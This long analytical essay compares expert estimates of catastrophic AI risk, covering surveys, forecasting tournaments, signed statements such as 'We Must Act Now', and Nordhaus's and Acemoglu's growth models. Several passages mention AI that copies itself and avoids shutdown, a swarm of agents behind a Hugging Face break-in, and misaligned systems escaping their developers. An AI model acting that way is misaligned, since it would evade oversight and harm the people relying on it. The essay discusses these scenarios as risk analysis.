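The two results are compatible. A researcher who gives extinction a 10% chance may think it nearly certain that AI will spread disinformation, and so mention disinformation first. The answers to AI Impacts' own list of worries support this reading. Portfolio reports that 83% of researchers in the latest round thought the spread of false information, such as deepfakes, deserved substantial or extreme concern over the next thirty years, and 46% thought the same of a powerful AI system with badly set goals. An open question measures what is on people's minds, while a request for a probability makes them consider a risk they may not have been thinking about. The 3% is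 therefore neither a probability of doom nor the share of researchers who take the risk seriously.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, thinks that asking for the probability of catastrophe is itself harmful. AI Impacts invited him to take part in its survey in 2023, but he declined after reading the questions. He told Scientific American, in *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, that many of them came from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". He particularly objected to questions that made respondents assume machines would one day outperform people at every task.

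This objection applies to only one of the four questions that mentioned extinction, the one that asked how good or bad the future would be once such machines existed. The other three asked directly about extinction or disempowerment, and respondents who thought such machines impossible could answer zero. The medians were still similar, at 5% for three of the questions and 10% for one.

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace responds to the broader suspicion that worried people are more likely to take part. The invitation described the topic only as the future of AI progress. Half of the respondents considered everyday risks such as misinformation and inequality before they saw any mention of extinction. About 95% of those who answered at least one question reached the end, so few can have left in protest. Only about 10% said they were particularly interested in the social effects of superhuman machines.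 Among people who had thought about them "a little" or "very little", the median risk estimate was also 5%.

People who could barely remember thinking about the subject gave the same answer as everyone else. This is Grace's best evidence that safety campaigners did not produce the result, but it is also a reason not to rely too heavily on the 5% figure. Much of that 5% may reflect how careful people answer when asked about something unfamiliar and frightening.

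Dietterich's refusal could itself bias the survey, if people who find the idea absurd stay away. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll that suggested this might explain about 10% of refusals. A simple calculation shows how much it could matter:

1. Of every 100 researchers invited in 2023, 15 answered and 85 did not.
2. If 10% of the 85 stayed away because they reject the premise, that is 8.5 people. Assume that all of them would have answered zero.
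3. Assume that the other 91.5 people would have answered like the actual respondents.
4. The median of the whole group is then the answer of the 50th person from the bottom. After the 8.5 zeros, that person is 41.5 places up among the remaining 91.5, or at about the 45th percentile of the actual answers.

Grace reports that the 45th percentile in 2023 was still 5%, so the correction leaves the old figure unchanged. The new one would probably fall back below 10%, because 49% of researchers in the latest round gave less than 10% and a shift of a few percentiles would be enough. The calculation depends on its third step, and nobody knows whether the people who ignored the invitation think like those who accepted it. This doubt is greater for O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, which had a response rate of 4%.

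Respondents' forecasts also depend on the wording of the question, for reasons unrelated to their attitude to risk. Portfolio reports that in the latest round, researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked about the automation of every occupation, the even-chance date was 2098. An occupation is little more than a set of tasks, so a gap of 56 years is very hard to justify.

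Estimates of small probabilities depend even more on how the question is asked. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute published an experiment on estimates of human extinction by 2100. People who answered in per cent gave a median of 5%. People who answered in the form "1 in X", and who saw examples of rare events such as being struck by lightning, gave a median of 1 in 15 million. The first answer is 750,000 times the second. The examples may have lowered the second answer as much as the percentage scale raised the first, so neither necessarily reflects what people believe. AI researchers also answered in per cent, so the level of their answers is less reliable than changes between rounds or differences between groups who answered in the same format.

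Surveys also differ widely in what they count as a "catastrophe". In a 2026 study from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, 272 experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks more than 10% likely to cause catastrophic harm by 2030, far above LEAP's 1% by the same year. IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* explains that the study's definition included any loss of more than $100 billion, which a single bad hurricane can cause, and serious enough damage to democracy or privacy.

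### Safety researchers

People who work on preventing an AI catastrophe give the highest estimates. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in AI safety and existential risk answered a survey connected with the Summit on Existential Security and agreed to make their answers public. Their most common estimates for extinction or disempowerment were between 20% and 29%. A second cluster gave 50% or more, including nine people who gave at least 70%. Some respondents disputed the terms. One would not count a future as disempowerment if humans' considered preferences still had a major influence on it, even if people as they are today no longer existed. Most economists would probably count such a future as a catastrophe.

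Public statements by individuals fall in a similar range. Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making AI systems share human values, wrote in September 2026 that he put the chance of human extinction from AI within a decade above 10%, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026). The same autumn, the non-profit Palisade Research published interviews with twelve current and former employees of AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, compared humanity's chances to a coin toss, according to the Czech site SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the risk at 10% or more, which he called absurdly high. Palisade acknowledges that it found interviewees through its own contacts, that people with something to say were more likely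 to agree to an interview, and that members of safety teams are over-represented.

All these samples are self-selected. A researcher who thinks the risk is one in a million will usually work on something else, and will not travel to a conference on existential security. The effect can be large outside the profession too. Before a public event at Harvard on existential risk from AI, the audience answered a question adapted from AI Impacts' survey of AI researchers. Their mean estimate was 50.5%, compared with 16.2% for the researchers in 2023. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to self-selection, and partly to changes in the wording and more than two years of AI progress between the surveys.

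Safety researchers can answer that they are worried because they know the subject. Severin Field's survey of 111 AI experts, *Why Do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), gives this some support. The experts least familiar with safety concepts were also the least concerned. Although 78% of those surveyed agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the claim that power is useful for almost any goal.

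This weakens the authority of AI researchers who dismiss the risk, since many of them have apparently never encountered the central argument for it. It does not establish that the argument is good, because people who already worry about AI read more about its dangers. Few economists are likely to know a term that four in five AI experts had never heard, so economists' silence on the subject may reflect unfamiliarity more than considered rejection.

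AI researchers' views also seem to vary with where they work. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers at AI companies and universities in August and September 2025. Twenty of them named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks, but the academics were more sceptical than the company researchers that it would lead to explosive growth. With only 25 interviews, this difference is only suggestive, but it does indicate that some AI researchers, as well as economists, have doubts about explosive growth.

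### What happened when the two sides argued

If the two sides disagreed because they didn't know each other's arguments, a long discussion should reduce the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this twice. In its 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, superforecasters and specialists in several risks spent months forecasting disasters, explaining their reasoning and trying to persuade one another, with prizes for doing this well. IDM cites about 3% as the tournament's estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction this century, but that was the AI specialists' median. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%, and few people in either group changed their forecasts much.

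The institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI to work out why they disagreed, a method researchers call adversarial collaboration. The concerned participants were all specialists, and the sceptics were mainly superforecasters. The concerned group's median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 was 20%, compared with 0.12% for the sceptics.

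The definition covered only extinction and unrecoverable collapse, such as a population that stays below one million for at least a million years. To check whether this strict definition had created the gap, the institute also asked for the chance that more than 60% of humanity would die within a five-year period before 2100. The sceptics' median rose to 1% and the concerned group's to 32%, so the gap was still very large.

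The two groups spent most of their effort looking for cruxes, which are questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change people's minds. One such question is whether independent testers will find an AI system that can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute calculated that the answer to one of the best cruxes would, on average, narrow the twenty-point gap between the groups' forecasts by about one percentage point.

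An invented example shows why the effect is so small. Suppose a sceptic would raise his estimate of the risk from 0.1% to 2% after an alarming test result, and a concerned specialist would lower hers from 20% to 17% if no such result came. Either way, they would remain at least fifteen percentage points apart. Neither is being unreasonable, because both have already allowed for such a result and they disagree mostly about what would happen much later.

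The two groups' forecasts were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. The sceptics therefore thought that AI could do great harm, but they expected the danger to develop slowly and doubted that it would cause extinction by 2100. They also relied more on how rarely such things have happened in the past, while the concerned group put more weight on arguments about a technology without precedent. More debate will not easily resolve that difference, because each side can understand the other's reasoning and still think it is the wrong kind of evidence.

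The institute chose these 22 people because they disagreed, so neither median represents a profession, and people who quote the 0.12% as the view of sober outsiders in general go too far. Superforecasters are not economists, though the sceptics' reasoning resembles that of economists who expect AI to spread as slowly as electricity did. But an economist can accept the history of electricity as a guide to growth and still think it a bad guide to machines with their own goals.

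### The forecasts side by side

| Group | Outcome | Deadline | Condition | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, 2026 (economists included) | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Slow progress to 2030 | 0.08% / 1% / 2% |
| LEAP experts, 2026 (economists included) | AI kills over 10% of humanity within five years | 2030 / 2050 / 2100 | Rapid progress to 2030 | 1% / 5% / 10% |
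| LEAP experts, 2026 (economists included) | AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | None | 62% |
| LEAP superforecasters, 2026 | AI causes 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | 2050 | None | 70% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | None | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment from AI | None | None | 10% |
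| Safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or disempowerment from AI | – | – | 20–29% (most common range, not a median) |
| AI specialists, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI | 2100 | None | 3% |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | Extinction from AI | 2100 | None | 0.38% |
| Concerned specialists, adversarial collaboration | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse from AI | 2100 | None | 20% |
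| Sceptics, adversarial collaboration | Extinction or unrecoverable collapse from AI | 2100 | None | 0.12% |

The safest comparisons are within a single study: LEAP's slow scenario with its rapid one, LEAP's experts with its superforecasters on smaller disasters, the tournament's specialists with its superforecasters, and the two sides of the adversarial collaboration. The AI researchers' answers from 2023 and 2024 are also comparable, because AI Impacts repeated the question. The safety leaders and the AI researchers are harder to compare, but they were asked about similar outcomes, and the gap between their answers is probably too large for wording alone to explain.

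The two 10% figures are barely comparable. LEAP's experts estimated the probability of mass death by 2100 if AI advances very fast. The AI researchers' question had no deadline and no such condition, and their estimates could include futures in which everyone survives but nobody has any power. No row in the table covers economists alone, so these surveys cannot show how far economists and safety researchers differ on the probability of catastrophe.

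## What economists and AI researchers have signed

Signed public statements can show where particular economists stand, but a signature only means that the person accepted a text, usually a short one drafted to suit many people. It doesn't show how likely the signer thinks the risk is, and a missing name may mean that someone disagreed, was cautious or didn't answer an email. Four statements from 2023 to 2026 are most informative when compared with one another, especially where the same person signed more than one.

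### What the four texts ask for

The starkest statement is the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, from 2023. In one sentence, its signatories say that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. They do not explain how AI would cause extinction or propose any measures. The center, a non-profit, wanted to make it easier to voice such concerns by showing how many experts shared them. Bengio signed, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

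The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, goes much further. It calls for a ban on developing AI that significantly outperforms all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. The ban would last until there was strong public support and a broad scientific consensus that developers could proceed "safely and controllably". A preamble lists "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" among the concerns, followed by loss of freedom and control and possibly extinction. None of the other three texts uses the word "disempowerment", but strictly speaking, people signed the demand for a ban and not the preamble.

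The economists' statement, "We Must Act Now", appeared on 13 July 2026. Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford organised it with Ajay Agrawal, Anton Korinek and Tom Cunningham. Korinek was then on leave at Anthropic, and Cunningham works at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. The organisers' announcement, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), reports more than 200 signatories, including 16 Nobel laureates. Reuters counted 15 laureates, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI's economic impact* (2026). By 15 July, nearly 2,000 people had signed.

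The statement has only four sentences, which Axios' *Top economists issue warning on AI's implications* (2026) prints in full:

1. AI may become "radically more powerful over the next 10 years".
2. This could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and far faster.
3. The risks include large-scale job displacement, and the opportunities include major gains in living standards.
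4. Economists, policymakers and technology leaders must study the economics of transformative AI now, and build the "incentives, guardrails, and institutions" to steer it towards complementing people.

The text does not mention loss of control, misalignment or extinction. Job displacement is the only risk it names, although the word "including" leaves room for others. "Guardrails" could equally mean safety tests for powerful models or better unemployment insurance.

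Fifteen days later, employees of AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". The blogger thezvi reproduces the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The employees write that their companies may be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then accelerate "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing AI development, but they do not ask for a slowdown now.

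| | Extinction statement, 2023 | Superintelligence statement, 2025 | We Must Act Now, 2026 | Pacing the Frontier, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Yes | In the preamble | No | No |
| Loss of control | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Loss of work | No | In the preamble | Yes | No |
| Request | Treat the risk as a global priority | Ban superintelligence until conditions are met | Research, incentives, guardrails and institutions | Tools for a possible slowdown |
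| Main signatories | AI researchers, executives, public figures | Scientists, public figures, members of the public | Economists, AI researchers, executives | Employees of AI companies |

Timing may explain part of the difference between the two statements of July 2026. The economists published theirs before the Hugging Face break-in became public, and the employees published theirs afterward. One of the employees who signed, a data engineer at Meta, called the break-in an undeniable warning sign.

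### Who signed more than one

At least two prominent scholars of the economics of AI signed the 2023 extinction statement, the most alarming of the four statements. Brynjolfsson signed it three years before he organised a letter that does not mention extinction. Gillian Hadfield, who has compared misalignment to an incomplete contract, also signed it.

The 2026 statement most likely omits the risk of machines escaping human control because the organisers wanted a broad coalition. Axios attributes the wide agreement to the organisers keeping the statement "tight and vague". The signatories include Paul Krugman from the left, Tyler Cowen from the right and Jason Furman from economic policymaking. Some of them would probably not have signed if the statement had included a sentence about that risk.

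Signing the text reveals little about a person's views on loss of control. The computer scientists who signed include Bengio, who has warned about loss of control for years, and LeCun, who has argued that general intelligence may be decades away. Even Bengio kept to economics in the comment he issued with his signature. He warned against "leaving most citizens behind", according to an Associated Press report in ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). An economist's failure to mention loss of control is therefore very weak evidence that the economist doesn't believe in the risk.

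Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, signed both July statements. The Los Angeles Times' *Economists, tech leaders warn AI could bring 'large-scale job displacement'* lists him among the technology leaders who joined the economists, and his name is among the first on the employees' list. He probably did not change his mind about human control in the fifteen days between the two statements.

The comments in Stanford's announcement are slightly more revealing because the economists chose their own words. Agrawal worried about a severe concentration of wealth, and Korinek worried that institutions would have only a few years to adapt. Acemoglu wanted AI to work "for the benefit of workers and society". None of them mentioned AI systems that people cannot control. Like the AI researchers' answers to an open question about their main concern, these comments suggest what comes to mind first.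 But the economists were commenting on a statement about the economy, so their focus on it is not surprising.

Academic economists could not sign "Pacing the Frontier", which was open only to employees of AI companies. A copy of the list from launch day (akrolsmir, 2026) has 1,134 signatories: 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google, 62 from Meta and a few from elsewhere. One OpenAI employee signed as a labour economist. Others may have the same training, since many gave only their employer and 267 gave no name.

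The superintelligence statement had almost 65,000 signatures within weeks. The Future of Life Institute's *Over 65,000 Sign to Ban the Development of Superintelligence* highlights scientists, business leaders, artists and politicians among the signatories, as well as eight Nobel laureates whose fields it does not give. It does not list economists as a group, but because it highlights only some signatories, this is no evidence that economists declined to sign.

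The signatures on "Pacing the Frontier" are also limited evidence of how dangerous the signatories think AI is, because people with very different views could support its request to prepare for a slowdown. Nate Kratzer, a data scientist at Meta, signed although he thinks good outcomes are the most likely ones. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell of Anthropic called it "insane and suicidal" to build machines smarter than people without knowing how to control them. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest AI safety organisations, complained that the text was still "softpedaling". Thezvi, who shares much of his alarm, defended the vagueness as necessary to get so many senior people to sign.

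The employees' list also doesn't show what most people in the industry think. By the first evening, 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's had signed, according to a count that thezvi quotes, which used headcounts from LinkedIn. The rest may have disagreed or not yet seen the statement. Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed it, so their employees were not defying them by signing.

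Economists' public argument over "We Must Act Now" was about government intervention. Axios quotes John Cochrane of the Hoover Institution objecting that policymakers would be acting "before they have any idea what they're doing". He was glad that nobody had steered the development of the steam engine, and thought that those who steered nuclear power had destroyed it. Acemoglu answered that the pursuit of AGI needs redirecting because it is in effect a plan to displace people from meaningful work.

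Neither man discussed loss of control in this exchange. Cochrane's objection is somewhat persuasive against detailed industrial policy, but steam is a poor example because governments did regulate boilers after repeated explosions. A safety researcher would add that learning from accidents in this way requires the early ones to be small.

### When the extinction warnings reached the press

In September 2026 the warnings became general news, partly because of Evan Hubinger's public estimate of the risk, and after that economists almost certainly knew about them. Kaushik Basu, a Cornell professor and former chief economic adviser to the Indian government, responded in Mint. He took the danger seriously and called the swarm of agents behind the Hugging Face break-in a disturbing preview.

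Basu doubts that proposals to pause or ban advanced AI will work, because companies and states are caught in a prisoner's dilemma. In this model from game theory, each party does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does, but if both do so, they end up worse off than if they had cooperated. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) had used the same comparison in July. The employees make much the same point in their statement, that competition puts any company or country that slows down alone at a disadvantage.

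Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma depends on how the racers see the danger. In the invented example below, two firms can each race or hold back. The third column shows the payoffs with no risk of disaster. The fourth includes the risk of a disaster that would lower each firm's payoff by 20, with a probability of 15% if one firm races and 17% if both do.

| This firm | Its rival | Payoff without the risk | Payoff with the risk |
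|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 3 | 3 |
| Races | Holds back | 5 | 5 − 0.15 × 20 = 2 |
| Holds back | Races | 0 | 0 − 0.15 × 20 = −3 |
| Races | Races | 1 | 1 − 0.17 × 20 = −2.4 |

Without the risk, racing gives a firm a higher payoff whether its rival holds back (5 against 3) or races (1 against 0), so both firms race and get 1 each instead of 3. This is Basu's dilemma, and only an outside authority that can punish racing will end it. With the risk, a firm that expects its rival to hold back prefers to hold back too, because 3 is more than 2. It races only if it expects its rival to race, because −2.4 is better than −3. Game theorists call this an assurance game. Firms in this game need proof of each other's restraint more than they need punishment, so tools for verifying restraint would help a lot.

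If the firms put the chance of disaster from a single racer below 10%, the payoff from racing alone is above 3 again, and the game goes back to being a prisoner's dilemma. Disagreement about the probability of catastrophe therefore affects both which policies can work and how urgent they are. A firm that believed the safety researchers' higher estimates would be easier to bring into an agreement than Basu's model implies, provided it counted enough of the loss as its own.

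Basu wants the United States and China to reach an agreement, but he sees no reason for America to race at full speed if they fail. He points out that the only country to use atomic bombs in war did so while it had a monopoly, and that restraint came after the Soviet Union had the bomb too. This argument is reasonable for deliberate attacks, which a rival can deter by threatening to retaliate, but poor for misaligned AI, because a second developer cannot deter a system that has escaped the first and adds another place where something can go wrong.

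Basu then writes that AI agents might turn against their creators, but that in "a more realistic scenario" a few super-rich people use AI to establish a global dictatorship. He gives no argument for this ranking. He proposes a special tax on the largest fortunes to fund payments to people on low incomes. Such a tax might restrain oligarchs who control powerful AI, but it would do little about AI that nobody controls. Still, for everyone outside the ruling group, the dictatorship he describes would be very much like disempowerment, so he shares more of the safety researchers' fear than his focus on the super-rich suggests.

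Duncan Weldon gave the warnings less attention. He writes a weekly column on markets for the Clark Center at the University of Chicago, which is known for polling leading economists. In Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (25 September 2026), he mentions the talk of extinction and notes that cynics can see why AI companies might exaggerate the power of their products before selling shares to the public. He adds that, whether or not one takes the scenario seriously, there are other risks that few can safely ignore.

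He means the risks of overvalued shares, circular financing and an economy that depends too heavily on one kind of investment. The largest cloud companies were set to invest about $800 billion in 2026. Weldon quotes a Goldman Sachs forecast that AI investment will rise from 1.8% of American GDP in 2026 to 2.8% in 2028. Goldman considered this normal for a major new technology, since investment in earlier ones had peaked at 2% to 5% of GDP.

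Weldon's worries are legitimate, and a crash could do great damage even if no AI system misbehaved. But he offers no reason to think extinction unlikely. The cynics give a reason to discount what executives say before a share sale, but it applies much less to academics such as Bengio. Weldon's column is a fair example of how an economic commentator can leave out the risk of extinction without rejecting it. He had limited space and a familiar danger to write about.

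### The change of tone on jobs

Economists became more worried about AI's effect on employment in 2026. Ben Casselman of the *New York Times*, quoted by the technology writer Irving Wladawsky-Berger, had previously seen economists treat the threat to jobs with scepticism "bordering on dismissiveness". He found that most still saw little evidence of disruption but had begun to take seriously the possibility that it would come soon. Brynjolfsson told the newspaper that there had been "a notable change in the profession".

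The Next Web's *200 economists just admitted they can't see* emphasizes Acemoglu and Simon Johnson's signatures on "We Must Act Now" because both had long played down the threat to jobs. Acemoglu still doubts that AI will advance as fast as its promoters claim, but recent breakthroughs have made him more concerned that AI could do to office work what robots did to factories, but faster.

The change is mostly in what economists think could happen. *We Must Act Now* (beSpacific, 2026) reports that a *Wall Street Journal* survey of 16 leading economists, taken about a month before the statement, found that half expected AI to cause no net change in the number of jobs, five expected net losses and three expected net gains. As in the growth survey, economists can expect a mild outcome and still worry seriously about a bad one.

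Economists show much less sign of a similar change in their views on human control of AI. Those in these reports talk about work, wages and preparation, and none describes changing his or her mind about whether people could lose control of AI. Brynjolfsson endorsed the warning about extinction three years before the profession's mood changed on jobs. Measuring a change in views on control would require asking the same economists the same question at least twice.

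Economists who worry more about jobs could worry either more or less about losing control of AI. Those who were surprised by how capable AI has become have a reason to worry more about both, because capability is one of the conditions for a takeover. But a firm replaces its accountants with AI only if it trusts the AI to do the accounts as instructed, so an economist who expects mass replacement because AI has become dependable may be less afraid that it will disobey.

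## Growth estimates by Nordhaus and Acemoglu

Economists who doubt that AI will transform growth can point to calculations by two Nobel laureates. William Nordhaus of Yale searched American data for signs that computers were about to make growth accelerate without limit, and found few. Daron Acemoglu of MIT added up what AI would save on the tasks it can do and estimated a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years. Neither economist estimated the risk that people lose control of AI, so their results are reassuring on that point only if modest growth means low risk.

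### Two routes to runaway growth

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, Nordhaus (2015) reports that the cost of a standard computation fell by about 53% a year between 1940 and 2012. He argues that such progress need not matter much for the whole economy, because people cannot eat electronic output and most production still needs labour, energy and materials. Its effect depends on how easily computing can replace other inputs, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. An elasticity of 1.25 means that when computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, firms use about 1.25% more of it relative to labour. Computing's share of their spending then rises even as its price falls. With an elasticity below 1, that share shrinks, and further progress in computing eventually has almost no effect on the economy as a whole.

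Growth could accelerate if consumers shift their spending towards goods whose productivity rises quickly. Suppose an economy makes only information, whose productivity rises by 10% a year, and handicrafts, whose productivity never rises. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 1.25, information's share of spending grows by about 2.5% a year, for example from 2% to 2.6% over a decade. Eventually people spend nearly all their money on information, and the economy grows at almost 10% a year. If the elasticity is below 1, handicrafts take a growing share of spending and growth falls towards zero, which economists call Baumol's cost disease, after William Baumol.

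Growth is more dramatic through the production route, because firms can use computers to make more computers. Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed workforce, an elasticity of 1.25 and information capital that improves by 10% a year. Growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. *Failed Singularity Model*, a blog post on the paper, points out that this happens even though the rate of innovation never changes. Workers' share of income shrinks towards zero, but by year 80 their wages are rising by 200% a year, because output grows faster than their share shrinks.

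The timing depends heavily on the elasticity and the speed of progress. In this kind of model, capital's share of income rises with the amount of "effective" (quality-adjusted) capital per worker. The table shows how much effective capital would have to grow to raise that share from 40% to 80%, the level at which Nordhaus's simulated growth passes 20% a year.

| Elasticity of substitution | Required growth in effective capital per worker | Years needed at 10% a year | Years needed if it doubles every year |
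|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 7,776 times | 94 | 13 |
| 2 | 36 times | 38 | 5 |
| 5 | 9.4 times | 23 | 3 |

The table shows why two people can accept the same model and still disagree by most of a century. Someone who expects AI to replace people in almost any job is assuming a high elasticity. The last column is not a forecast, since most capital is buildings and ordinary machines, which do not double in quality every year.

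### Seven tests on American data

Nordhaus defined the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20% a year. He then proposed seven tests, using the national accounts, of whether the economy is heading there, one for the consumer route and six for the production route.

| What should happen before a singularity | What the American data showed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending shifts to goods with fast-falling prices | A slight shift the other way, which cost about 0.1 points of growth a year | Negative |
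| Productivity growth speeds up | An average of 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014, with a slight decline | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises towards 100% | A rise of almost half a point a year since 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper, relative to wages, ever faster | A fall of 1.5% a year in the 1990s, then 0.5% | Negative |
| Capital grows much faster than output | Slower growth than output | Negative |
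| Information capital makes up a rising share of all capital | Software rose from 0.7% in 1990 to 1.6% in 2012 | Positive |
| Wages grow faster | 2.0% a year in the 1990s, then 1.1% | Negative |

Five of Nordhaus's seven tests for an approaching singularity came out negative, and even the two positive ones imply that it is far off. At recent rates, capital's share of income would reach 80% around 2100, and information capital would take more than a century to dominate. Nordhaus also checked whether the statistics missed a boom in free online services. He estimated their unmeasured value at roughly 0.7% of GDP in 2015, which would have added only 0.04 percentage points a year to productivity growth over twenty years.

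These are good tests of whether an acceleration had begun, but much weaker tests of whether one was coming. The data end between 2012 and 2014 and record how firms used computers that could do a narrow range of things. The journal version, Nordhaus (2021), also predates ChatGPT. Nordhaus says that a singularity would require AI able to do everything people do, including changing flat tyres and reading bedtime stories. If AI reached that point, the elasticity would be far higher than anything in his data. *Are we approaching the singularity?*, a forum post, asked whether his tests were a good check on predictions about AI. The tests could refute a claim made in 2015 that explosive growth was already under way, but few people made that claim.

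Nordhaus calls his conclusion tentative and suggests repeating the tests as new data arrive. He also expects that the decline of labour income "will flash sufficient warning signals" for people to prepare. That expectation is plausible if capital's share keeps rising by half a percentage point a year, but much less plausible if effective capital starts to double annually.

Near the end of his paper, Nordhaus also raises a version of the safety researchers' worry. He warns that superintelligent machines might develop their own ethics and laws and become adversaries of humanity. He expects that people would need a team to work out how to protect humans from machines, and that defence spending might rise well above 5% of output. None of his seven tests would detect such an adversary, because they all measure prices, incomes and quantities of goods.

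### Acemoglu's multiplication

Acemoglu studied a shorter period and a more ordinary technology. Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, first circulated in 2024, relies on a version of Hulten's theorem, a standard result about how savings in one part of an economy add up. If road haulage accounts for 5% of an economy's costs and becomes 10% cheaper, total factor productivity (TFP), the output from a given amount of labour and capital, rises by about 0.5%. For AI, the calculation is:

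TFP gain ≈ share of tasks AI can affect × share of those where using it pays × labour's share of costs × labour cost saved per task

Acemoglu took his inputs from other researchers' studies:

1. AI can affect about 20% of the economy's tasks.
2. Within ten years, firms will find it profitable to use AI in about 23% of those tasks, which leaves 4.6% of all tasks.
3. AI saves about 27% of the labour cost of a task. Labour makes up roughly 57% of total costs, so the task becomes about 15% cheaper.
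4. A saving of about 15% on 4.6% of tasks raises productivity by about 0.7%.

This is the gain for the whole decade. Acemoglu then lowers the estimate because the experiments mostly covered easy tasks with a clear measure of success. In June 2026, he still put the gain at roughly 0.55%, or 1% to 1.5% of GDP (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Nobel Laureate Daron Acemoglu on the 'brainless' AI discourse*).

Since the inputs are multiplied, doubling any one doubles the result, but some can rise further than others. The table repeats the calculation with larger, invented inputs but keeps labour's share at 57%.

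| Case | Tasks AI can affect | Share where it pays | Labour cost saved | TFP gain in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's inputs | 20% | 23% | 27% | 0.7% |
| Saving per task doubles | 20% | 23% | 54% | 1.4% |
| AI can affect three times as many tasks | 60% | 23% | 27% | 2.1% |
| Using AI pays in most cases | 20% | 80% | 27% | 2.5% |
| All three changes | 60% | 80% | 54% | 14.8% |

The estimated gain depends most on how many tasks AI takes on. In Acemoglu's estimate, firms use AI profitably in 4.6% of tasks. That share could rise almost 22-fold before it reaches 100%, while the saving per task could rise less than fourfold before reaching the same limit. *AI Economics* (2026), a website that compares Acemoglu's estimate with a higher one by Anthropic, attributes the whole gap to the saving per task. A larger saving per task can explain moderate differences, but anyone who expects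 a gain twenty times as large as Acemoglu's must think that AI will take on many more tasks.

Other economists estimate larger gains. In *AI and Growth*, Aghion and Bunel (2024) applied Acemoglu's formula with their own reading of the evidence and got a median of about 0.7 points of extra productivity growth a year, roughly ten times his figure. By comparing AI with past technological revolutions, they got between 0.8 and 1.3 points. Jonathan Haskel of Imperial College London expects up to one point a year in the United States and about 0.3 in Europe, according to a talk announcement from MS2Discovery, a Canadian research institute. In the table, the case with all three changes comes to about 1.4 points a year. These would be large gains for the United States, where productivity has grown by about 2% a year since 1947, according to MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?*, but they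 are far below explosive growth.

Even the most extreme inputs to this formula would not produce explosive growth. If AI did every task and labour cost nothing, costs would fall by 57% and the same spending would buy 2.3 times as much output. Spread over ten years, that is growth of almost 9% a year, and then it would stop. Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small changes, so the exact figure means little. But the calculation shows that people who expect 30% growth for years on end disagree with Acemoglu about more than his inputs. They think AI will also speed up the growth of capital or technology, which his formula does not include.

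### When AI also does research

Acemoglu left AI's effect on science out of his estimate because he did not expect it to produce large advances within ten years. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) calls the effect on innovation a "crucial open question". An invention like the light bulb raises productivity growth only until everyone has it, while one that helps people make further discoveries, like the microscope, raises it for much longer.

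In a 2017 paper on AI and growth, the economists Philippe Aghion, Ben Jones and Charles Jones analyzed what happens when AI takes over research. Suppose, for example, that today's researchers need ten years to double the level of technology, and that each further doubling takes 1.5 times as much research as the last because the easier ideas are found first. With a fixed number of human researchers, successive doublings take 10, 15 and 22.5 years. Now suppose that AI does the research, and that each doubling of technology also doubles the number of AI researchers that firms can run. The second doubling then needs 1.5 times the work but has twice the workforce, so it takes 7.5 years. The third takes 5.6 years and the fourth 4.2. If this pattern continued forever, infinitely many doublings would happen within 40 years.

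No real economy could do that, so the assumptions must fail at some point, and they might fail from the start. If each doubling needs three times as much research as the last, the AI researchers take 10, 15 and 22.5 years, just as the humans did in the first case. Automating research therefore leads to an explosion only if the AI workforce grows faster than ideas become harder to find, and nobody has measured this well enough to know whether it would.

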